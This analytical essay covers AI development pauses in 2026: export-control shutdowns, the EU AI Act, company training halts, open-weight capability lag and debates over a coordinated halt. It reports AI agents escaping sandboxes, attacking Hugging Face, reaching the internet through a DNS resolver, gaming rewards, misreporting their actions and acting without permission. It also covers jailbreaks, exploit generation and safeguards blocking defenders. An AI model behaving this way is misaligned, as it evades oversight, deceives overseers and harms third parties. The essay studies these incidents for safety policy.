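The executive order that President Trump signed ten days before the shutdown looks much milder. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), developers may give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The order states that nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing. Its threshold concerns only what a model can do. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so a benchmark of that model's hacking ability would not have resolved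 a dispute about safeguards. Early access could still give government testers time to look for bypasses.

The order is less voluntary than it looks, because Commerce still has its export powers. When a congressman asked what would make the next company come forward, Kessler said companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't. A person familiar with the shutdown had called it a "de-facto licensing regime". The government finished the voluntary framework by August 1, but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump in September to publish it. A company that hasn't seen the framework can't easily tell what would keep its model online.

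Six companies signed the White House Accord at the end of September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of its terms as "police yourselves". A company's board could already withdraw a model after a bad audit, but the accord gives no official the power to force it to. *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026) reports that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding.

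The EU's AI Act comes closest to the process Anthropic said it wanted and to the law Amodei later proposed for the US. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information about general-purpose models, test them, and require a provider to reduce a risk, restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market. The Commission can require safety measures when its evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about a risk to the EU as a whole. A provider that disobeys faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provider normally has a right to be heard first, except in urgent cases, and can challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

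The Amazon finding would probably have led to a different outcome in the EU. If weaker models on sale in Europe could do the same things, the Commission would have struggled to show a serious and substantiated concern about Fable 5 in particular. But evaluations and hearings take time, and a truly dangerous universal jailbreak could cause harm within days. The act also largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so it offers less control over training.

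Export law has the opposite strengths. Commerce stopped Fable 5 within a day of Amazon's call, about as fast as a government can act. Because the order covered foreign employees, it could also have disrupted work inside the company. Such speed is useful against the worst jailbreaks. A sensible export law would let officials suspend a model at once, but require them to show their evidence to an independent reviewer within days and lift the order if a repair or a comparison with other models removed the grounds for it. In June 2026, Anthropic instead had to negotiate for more than two weeks with the department that had issued the order.

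## What developers held back in 2026, and why

The order that took Fable 5 offline was unusual. In 2026, companies more often chose to hold back a model or stop work on it, and they gave their reasons publicly. They delayed some releases because they feared people would misuse the model, but when they stopped training, they were mostly worried about what the model might do without anyone manipulating it.

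### Releases that Anthropic held back over misuse

Anthropic revealed Claude Mythos Preview in April but gave it only to selected partners, for security work, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Fortune (2026) reported that the company kept every Mythos-class model from the public partly because Mythos was so good at getting past cyber defences that Anthropic considered it too dangerous to release. Amodei wrote in June that the model had shown "very real risks to cybersecurity", with the potential to disrupt finance, critical infrastructure and national security.

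For about two months, while the public waited, partners could use a restricted model to look for flaws in their own software. On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5, which was more capable than any model it had previously sold to the public. Fable 5 still had the dangerous ability, but it came with classifiers meant to block use of that ability. The wait did not settle whether the classifiers were good enough, since officials heard about the Amazon jailbreak two days after the release.

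In his November essay, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers did not meet the standard it thought more capable models needed. The pause delayed some launches. The company tied the end of the pause to better classifiers, not to a date. Of everything companies held back in 2026, this comes closest to a developer stopping because its models were too easy to manipulate.

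Amodei announced a separate six-week delay in the same essay as this pause. The delay applies only to pre-training, which Anthropic moved from November to January, so it concerns a model that doesn't exist yet. Some press reports merged the two decisions. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a single delay to a model's public release. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) treats the decisions separately.

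### Training that OpenAI stopped after its agents escaped

In July, thousands of OpenAI's agents, which no outsider had manipulated, broke out of a sandbox, a test environment meant to be isolated from the internet. Hundreds of them took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, as Kahn (2026) recounts in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*.

OpenAI's response was broader than the two-week pause in reinforcement learning that most reports mentioned. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on tasks where they could execute code or use tools that reach the internet. It then decided which kinds of work could safely restart.

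The company used the time to isolate risky work more strictly and to monitor training and testing that it had not monitored before. Detectors now examine a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. When the system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to stop the run unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

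These measures failed their first known test. On September 20, an agent working on an information-search task found that it could reach a DNS resolver, a service that translates website names into numerical addresses. It used the resolver to send questions to a public chatbot, although it was not supposed to have internet access. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown did not work, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

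On September 25 OpenAI announced that it had stopped training its most capable models, evaluating them, and running them with tools. It promised to resume only after it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tried again to break its own system. It also abandoned the model that had escaped and planned to train a new one from scratch. In *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, Condon (2026) quotes the company as expecting to "hit pause" again as AI develops.

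Four weeks later, on October 23, OpenAI said it had resumed frontier training. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that OpenAI had barred all internet access from that training. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* says the company built offline environments and set its strongest models to attack them. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines (simulated computers meant to contain whatever runs inside them), new routes to the internet, and ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. These findings are better evidence that the pause was useful than a list of new rules would be, because OpenAI found the weaknesses before an agent in training could use them.

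### The release that OpenAI cancelled

Three days after announcing that pause, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company confirmed the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was less honest about which actions it had taken. It also pushed ahead without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. Zeff (2026) adds in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help, so OpenAI gave up a commercial improvement.

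Both faults can occur without an attacker. A user could give GPT-6.1 Astra an innocent task, and the model could do something the user had not authorised and then give a false account of what it had done. Even a perfect defence against jailbreaks would therefore not have made the model ready for release.

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra without setting a later release date, and chose to improve the safety of later models instead. By November, outside testers were publishing results for GPT-6.2 Astra, so OpenAI skipped one release but was not out of the market for long.

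OpenAI handled a model trained for very long tasks differently, pausing internal access after the model failed in ways that existing tests had not covered, according to *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*. OpenAI turned those failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and gave users more control before restoring limited access.

### Anthropic also stopped work over misalignment

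Anthropic's restrictions on release were about misuse, but the company also stopped some training and testing in the summer because of what its models had done. After the break-ins it disclosed on July 30 and the separate incident that UK AISI reported, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and briefly paused its own. It also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. (An environment is a set of tasks together with the rules for rewarding the model.)

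Before restarting the training, Anthropic built a classifier that blocks an agent's attempts to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked outside testers to phrase limits as instructions instead of descriptions. For example, a prompt would tell a model not to use the internet instead of stating that it has no internet access, because that statement may be false, as it was in the July cases. By August 31 most of the training had resumed, but some high-risk environments still needed manual review or a better classifier.

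Anthropic had slowed down for similar reasons earlier in the year without announcing it. In February it discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training because the model was learning to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly. The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer", even when the task didn't mention one. In April the company froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10 percent of those in use.

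To test whether this sort of cleaning matters, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments in which cheating was rewarded. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, misbehaved less. The result suggests that a month spent repairing training environments can prevent serious misbehaviour. But the repairs did not prevent the July break-ins, and Anthropic suspects that flawed environments it had missed contributed to them.

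### Two cases with both causes

OpenAI's decision about Astra in August is harder to classify. On August 7 the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then still in development, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company would pause any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. By August 18 OpenAI had moved some of this work to new, more secure environments, giving priority to safety research, but a significant amount was still on hold. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was also waiting while the company tested the safeguards on smaller runs.

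An ability to break into well-defended systems is dangerous whether a thief, a dishonest employee or the model itself uses it. OpenAI encrypted Astra's weights to protect against people who might steal the model and remove its refusals, and monitored its reasoning for signs that the model itself was misaligned. Sam Altman also said that OpenAI's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

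OpenAI's explanations did not quite agree. It told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Fortune, 2026), but its announcement named the Hugging Face attack as one of two developments that had made the work urgent. Astra had taken no part in that attack. OpenAI would probably have tightened its security for either reason, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to the slowdown.

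Anthropic also delayed pre-training, both to secure the weights, which is partly a defence against manipulation, and to improve the next model's alignment, which is not. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports Amodei's statement that no particular incident prompted the delay. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

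Amodei mentioned a smaller decision that shows the same mixture. Anthropic limited employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls, which can catch misbehavior by employees as well as by agents.

### What manipulability stopped

| What the company held back | How long | Main cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic: public release of Mythos-class models | April to June 9 | Misuse |
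| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models | Two weeks in the summer | Mostly misalignment |
| Anthropic: cybersecurity tests and riskier training | Up to several weeks; some training still paused on August 31 | Misalignment |
| OpenAI: internal work on Astra | From August 7, until each kind of work met the new rules | Both |
| OpenAI: training, tests and tool use for its most capable models | Announced September 25; resumed by October 23 | Misalignment |
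| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Permanently | Misalignment |
| Anthropic: general release of new frontier models | Until its misuse classifiers improve | Misuse |
| Anthropic: pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks, November to January | Both |

Misuse alone explains only two of these decisions, both of which delayed a release. Whenever a company stopped training, misalignment was at least part of the reason, so most of the training pauses of 2026 are not evidence that jailbreaks are stopping AI development. OpenAI's September pause, for example, would have been just as necessary if nobody outside the company had ever tried to manipulate its models.

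Anthropic twice kept models from the public because it did not trust its safeguards against misuse, and its worry about stolen weights helped delay training. So far, vulnerability to manipulation has been a reason to release a model later or to put security in place before building it, but not to give up on building it.

The public record may also make misalignment look more important than it was. If an agent breaks into another organisation, the victim may report it, but a company that finds a weakness in a classifier can postpone a launch without telling anyone. Anthropic disclosed its pause on general release in an essay, after it had already delayed some launches. Other companies may have delayed launches without disclosing it.

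### How much outsiders could check

Outsiders could check the incidents better than they could check the pauses. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI published technical reports and brought in the research groups METR and Redwood Research. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Redwood concluded the agents were trying to achieve high scores, not carrying out a longer-term scheme. Anthropic also arranged a METR review. But a review of what went wrong does not show how much training a company stopped, or for how long.

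The dates of OpenAI's summer slowdown are uncertain. TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026) notes that the company never said when the slowdown began or when it expected development to return to a normal pace. Kahn dates the start of the two-week pause to late July, weeks before the company announced it.

Anthropic's account also came late. In mid-August it said its most capable models would not require a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. At the end of the month it revealed that it had paused some training for several weeks (Axios, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). Both statements can be true because the pause covered only certain environments, but anyone relying on the first would have had little reason to suspect that Anthropic was slowing down.

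The pre-training delay is the hardest to verify. On the discussion forum LessWrong, a reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pre-training some models and been about to move its computers to post-training anyway. Another replied that a false announcement this public would probably lead someone to blow the whistle. That is some reassurance, but a whistleblower would be less likely to come forward about a real delay that simply suited the company's schedule.

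Anthropic has described some of how it is using the time. It had already moved dozens of technical staff from improving capabilities to work on alignment, security and safeguards, and it is now moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capabilities leads. According to Constantin, Anthropic also reports that it has fixed over 18,000 internal security issues. That number is evidence of effort, but outsiders don't know how serious the issues were or how many remain, so they can't tell how much harder the weights have become to steal.

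METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture now have evaluators inside Anthropic with roughly the same access as employees. They could help most by confirming how the company used its computers between November and January, and by testing its security before and after that period.

### Approval, distrust and suspected motives

Experts who commented through the Science Media Centre mostly approved of the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, but did not want such decisions to depend on the company. Fazl Barez called it "great news" that companies would stop a release when a model fell short on safety tests. He warned, however, that training a model to do better on the tests it failed may not fix the underlying fault, and that OpenAI would therefore need to show that any improvement holds in new situations.

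Denis Newman-Griffis, who wants governments to write the rules, welcomed OpenAI's decision to withhold the model as "one small step". Andrea Baronchelli thought the decision was right, but noted that OpenAI had not released enough information to show how likely the model was to cause harm. Baronchelli's research suggests that tests of single agents can miss what happens when many of them interact, and that a swarm could amplify one agent's failure to respect limits.

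Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, thought the August pause was a positive sign and said that pacing should mean taking enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, not waiting for a fixed period. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and that serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing. The September escape, a few weeks later, supported his point about controls.

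In Muncaster (2026), *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns*, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security complains that the companies had warned everyone else for more than a year that safeguards were needed but had not put them in place themselves.

Critics also suspect commercial motives. In June, The Executive Brief described critics who saw Anthropic's talk of a global pause as cover for its planned share sale. In September, Nolan observed that OpenAI and Anthropic were both reportedly preparing to go public at valuations of around a trillion dollars, and that each seemed to be trying to look more careful than the other without slowing down enough to lose customers. Anthropic raised a record $81 billion when it listed on November 19. It announced the pre-training delay 11 days later, too late to help sell those shares, although its existing reputation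 for caution may have helped.

OpenAI may have had other motives. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety non-profit Fathom considered OpenAI's effort genuine but told Axios that more of the company's researchers would have left without a pause. TechSpot wondered how much Bernie Sanders had influenced the company. About a week before OpenAI's August announcement, Sanders had threatened Senate action against companies that did not pause.

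Amodei openly counts on some of these incentives. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, because he has found that those companies then take more interest in the practices. A pause that helps with recruitment can still make a model safer. But commercial incentives also discourage caution, which is a more serious problem. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that some of Anthropic's investors wanted Amodei to say less about the dangers of AI, and now that the company is publicly traded, it has many more investors who may not want to wait.

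## Does holding back one developer's model hold back the danger?

In the spring of 2026, while Anthropic kept its Mythos-class models from the public, Chinese developers continued to publish models that anyone could download. Holding a model back reduces the danger only while attackers can't get the same help elsewhere. How long the reduction lasts depends largely on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones.

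### How far behind open-weight models are

Researchers measure how far an open-weight model lags behind closed models by finding the date when a closed model first reached the same score on a set of tests. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. *Open-weight models*, a running list of estimates by the research group Epoch AI, gives an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026.

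In cybersecurity, most of the estimates concern two models from the Chinese company Z.ai. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) tested GLM-5.2, which came out in June. Barry assessed its successor, GLM-5.3, for Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

There is less evidence on biology. The safety non-profit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biology and cyber tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

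| Subject | Open-weight model | Lag | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days | Raschka, December 2026 |
| General ability | Average of the best models | 4 months | Epoch AI, May 2026 |
| General ability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months | CAISI, July 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months | CAISI, July 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months | UK AISI, July 2026 |
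| Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Barry, October 2026 |
| Biology | GLM-5.2 | "A few months" | SaferAI, in The Next Web |

The measured gap depends a good deal on the test. UK AISI put GLM-5.2 four months behind on short hacking tasks but nearly seven months behind on long attacks against a simulated company network. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) relays Z.ai's report that GLM-5.3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws, but Epoch AI's broader index puts GLM-5.3 more than half a year behind. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models tend to be more useful than open ones with similar scores, in ways that benchmarks don't capture well.

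An average lag is also a poor guide to sudden jumps. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest advances in hacking ability that UK AISI had ever measured. In July, testers tried Kimi K3 on 41 real flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome. It never managed the most serious kind of attack, which lets the attacker run any code on the target, while the best closed models managed it for 20 of the flaws on average (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). By October, Anthropic had found that GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview in tests of this kind (reported in Abdullahi, *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, 2026). Z.ai had published GLM-5.3's weights in August, so a model that anyone could download came close to Mythos Preview in these tests within about five months of the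 April jump.

### What a six-month lead can buy

The lag limits how long one company can keep an ability from attackers. Suppose a developer finishes a model in January that is very good at finding flaws in software, and an open-weight model catches up in July. Attackers with this ability would at first do damage at a rate of $1 billion a year. Defenders with it would need two years to fix the flaws, and the rate of damage would fall steadily to zero as they worked. Suppose also that attackers would get past the safeguards on any public release.

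| Who gets the model in January | Defenders start | Attackers start | Total damage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone | January | January | $1 billion |
| Nobody | July | July | $1 billion, six months later |
| Defenders only | January | July | About $560 million |

If only defenders have the model, they have done a quarter of the work by July. Damage then starts at $750 million a year and falls to zero over the remaining 18 months, for a total of $562.5 million (½ × 1.5 × $750 million).

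Keeping the model from the public after July would prevent none of this damage, and honest users would have to do without it. But the benefit of the first six months lasts beyond the developer's lead if defenders have used the time. If nobody has the model, the same damage is only delayed. This is a weakness of halting training as a remedy for hacking, because defenders can't use a model that nobody has trained. This weakness matters less for biological weapons, since governments can tighten checks on DNA orders or stockpile vaccines without the model.

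### What protects the open-weight models

A lead matters more because open-weight models refuse dangerous requests less firmly than the best closed ones, even before anyone tampers with their weights. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most hacking requests that stated a malicious purpose, even when testers used public jailbreaks. But it never refused when it worked as an agent on ten tasks that involved building attacks on real flaws. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, though much more often than American ones. SaferAI reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive hacking or biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test.

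GLM-5.2 did better against prompt injection. None of the publicly known attacks that CAISI tried could hijack it, although adaptive attacks succeeded sooner against it than against American closed models. Resistance to prompt injection protects the model's users, but not the people a malicious user targets.

Z.ai was more careful with GLM-5.3. In August it held back the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, and gave selected security partners access in the meantime. Baptista and Chen quote Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly justifying such a delay on safety grounds. Z.ai also trained the model to refuse malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests. But Anthropic found the model's safeguards easy to bypass, and the delay gave defenders only a very short head start.

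### Copying closed models through their answers

A developer can copy some of a closed model's ability without stealing its weights. In a process called distillation, it sends the model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. If open-weight developers depend on distillation, a company that withholds a model also deprives them of training data, and their lag behind closed models could grow. Withholding the model might then gain more time than current estimates of the lag suggest.

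Nobody outside these companies knows how much they depend on distillation. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), researchers at the software company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, but they did not prove it and Z.ai did not comment. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so badly on the hardest attacks. That is plausible, because a model trained on another's answers may learn common methods without learning to handle unfamiliar problems. But a model that was simply a few months behind would probably show the same pattern.

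Companies can make copying harder by monitoring for it and banning accounts, as they do for other misuse. They can't prevent it entirely while they sell answers to the public, because a competitor could train on any of those answers.

### Whether defenders can use the time

UK AISI describes the lag as "preparation time" for defenders who have access to the best closed models. Mozilla has used that time well. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Firefox, 14 of them serious, within two weeks in early 2026. Mozilla sent users the fixes in Firefox 148, and in Firefox 150 it fixed the 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found (Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*). Mozilla argues that attackers used to gain an advantage by spending months finding a single flaw, and that this advantage shrinks if defenders can find flaws cheaply too (quoted in The Next Web's *Mozilla patched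 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*).

Finding a flaw doesn't protect people until they install the fix. Until then, the fix can help attackers, who can study the repaired code to work out what was wrong with the old version. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested this with GLM-5.3 in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*. Mozilla publishes some fixes in its source code before it sends them to users. The model used these fixes to build attacks that worked on all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26. Each attack could read files on a visitor's computer as soon as a web page loaded.

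Each working attack on Firefox cost about $1,000 in computing and took between 12 and 48 hours. The whole project cost over $100,000 because the team first had to build a realistic test environment. Similar spending on Chrome produced no working attack. Firefox and Chrome now update every week, but an attacker who needs two days can still strike before the next update.

Software makers can't fully protect themselves by keeping their code secret. Anthropic gave 21 fixes for the core of Windows, whose source code isn't public, to Mythos Preview, and the model turned them into eight complete attacks. Attackers may not need a fix to study. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a programmer whose AI agents found a flaw from a rough idea of what it was, well before the public fix. Open-source projects often share news of a flaw privately while they prepare a repair, which becomes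 much riskier if attackers can find the flaw from a rumour.

The PHP flaws of October 2026 posed the same problem, because each website owner had to install the fix. A head start is therefore more useful if developers and governments use part of it to get fixes installed, as well as to find more flaws.

### The cost of refusing defenders

Safeguards can also hinder defenders by blocking their work as if it were an attack. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face tried to investigate with American models, but their safeguards blocked the requests. It used GLM-5.2 instead, according to Axios. Programmes such as Anthropic's Glasswing give some defenders early access to stronger models, but a company that has just discovered a break-in may have no time to apply.

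Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because a criminal gang can change its methods within a week and a hospital can't (The Next Web). Both are partly right. Hugging Face employs people who can run a large model and understand its findings, while most hospitals can't use open weights in an emergency. But the case shows that a refusal can harm a victim without hindering an attacker, who can also download GLM-5.2. Developers could avoid some of this harm by approving organisations for emergency use in advance.

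### The race with China

Opponents of a slowdown argue that if American companies wait, Chinese companies will catch up and less careful developers will build the most capable models. The size of the American lead gives a rough idea of how soon this could happen. Anthropic's six-week delay would use up nearly half of a 93-day lead, or about a fifth of a lead of six to seven months. Chinese companies may also have better models they haven't released, in which case the real lead is shorter.

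China's government has not endorsed a slowdown, according to Captain Compliance. President Xi Jinping has supported open weights while stressing "human control" over AI. Stanford researcher Graham Webster notes that China's rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse. So there is little reason to expect China to stop because the US does.

But Chinese developers are under some of the same pressures. Captain Compliance relays security researchers' report that Kimi K3 escaped a closed test environment, much as American models have. Z.ai's delay suggests that at least one Chinese company worries about how people will use its models. Money may also run short. Interconnects predicted in mid-2026 that Chinese open-weight laboratories would be the first to struggle to raise funds, perhaps by the end of the year, and that their models would show the effect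 three to nine months later. It is too early to tell whether that was right.

The US restricts exports of advanced chips to China, and some people hope this leaves room for a slowdown, since a rival short of chips can't take full advantage of one. The evidence is mixed. CAISI found that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier in the spring of 2026, and The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports CAISI's view that Chinese models were losing ground. But Sivesind's *Alert* (2026) presents GLM-5.2 as exactly what the controls were meant to prevent, because it did about as well as Mythos at finding flaws. It was much worse at exploiting those flaws, and in CAISI's tests it scored 21 percent at building attacks, against 57 percent for Mythos Preview. The controls may therefore help to preserve a lead of months, but they haven't produced a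 lead of years. They also do nothing to stop rivals from copying a model, which takes far fewer chips than training a leading one from scratch.

Verifying a joint halt would be hard for a similar reason. Inspectors can count chips in large data centres and look for big new training runs. But noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that Z.ai says GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every improvement came from post-training. An inspector who watched only for new pre-training runs would have missed the whole advance in hacking ability. Checking post-training requires access to a company's staff and records as well as its buildings. Anthropic has given roughly this access to its embedded evaluators, whom Amodei considers the key to verifying any promise to slow down. China and the US would have to grant similar access to each other or to a neutral body, and both governments would worry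 about spying.

### Whether a halt stores up a later jump

Belrose's warning that a pause would end in a sudden jump rests on the idea of stored-up computing power. Chipmakers keep producing chips during the halt, and researchers keep finding ways to use them better. When the halt ends, a developer can apply all of this at once to a single training run. If the available computing grows by a factor c each year and better methods make it go a times as far, the first run after a halt of T years is effectively larger than the last run before it by a factor of

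(c × a)ᵀ

If computing doubles each year and methods improve threefold, the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the combined jump after a two-year halt is 6², or 36-fold. The jump is fourfold if the halt also stops research on methods, and ninefold if research continues but nobody adds chips. With these numbers, the methods developed during a halt contribute more to the jump than the chips added.

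Recent models suggest that methods matter a great deal. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, released in 2025, took less than a quarter of the training computation of the original GPT-4, yet it scores much higher on Epoch's index of ability. Kimi K2.5 roughly matched Grok 4, which was half a year older, with a little over 1 percent of Grok 4's estimated computation. That estimate is speculative, but the saving would be large even if it were ten times too high. Copying might account for some of Kimi's gains.

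This weakens the claim that unused chips would cause most of the jump. There would still be a jump, because researchers would keep developing better methods during a halt that restricted only training. They need computing to test their ideas, so the halt would probably slow them somewhat, but not stop them. A government could limit the jump by raising the permitted size of training runs in steps, though it would have to enforce each step when companies most wanted to go faster.

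Short delays hardly raise the problem. At the sixfold yearly rate in the example, capability grows by about 23 percent in six weeks. If only one company waits, its competitors continue to advance, so the public doesn't suddenly go from old models to far more capable ones.

### One company, one country or many

The objection that attackers will go elsewhere is strongest against a company that acts alone. Attackers may not have to wait for an open-weight model, since Grok 4.5 cost only $58 to jailbreak in July. A single company's restraint delays them only if its model is well ahead of every poorly protected alternative, as Mythos Preview was in April. The objection is much weaker when the restraint is meant to address misalignment. If a company's own agents might break into other people's systems, stopping them prevents that harm whatever its competitors do.

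If the leading American companies held back together, they would not have to fear losing customers to each other. Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff in September that the company could coordinate a voluntary slowdown with other laboratories, but that some might refuse, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

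Antitrust law is another obstacle. US law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to delay new products closely resembles an agreement to limit supply, even if the motive is safety. Companies can defend sharing safety techniques more easily than agreeing on how fast to develop AI. Amodei describes some forms of coordination as "legally challenging" and says they will need government support. Congress could write an exemption, or it could require every company to meet the same conditions, so that companies would slow down to comply with the law and wouldn't need an agreement with their rivals.

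Such a law could still delay the danger only until Chinese models catch up, and to achieve even that it would have to cover American open-weight developers such as Amazon. The voluntary federal framework reportedly leaves out open models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) says Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer and decided against it.

An international halt that included China would answer the race argument for as long as everyone complied. The difficulties are verifying compliance and handling what happens when the halt ends, but neither is a reason for one company to release an unsafe model today. Even under a perfectly enforced halt, attackers could keep using GLM-5.3, and website owners and hospitals would still have to fix the flaws it can find.
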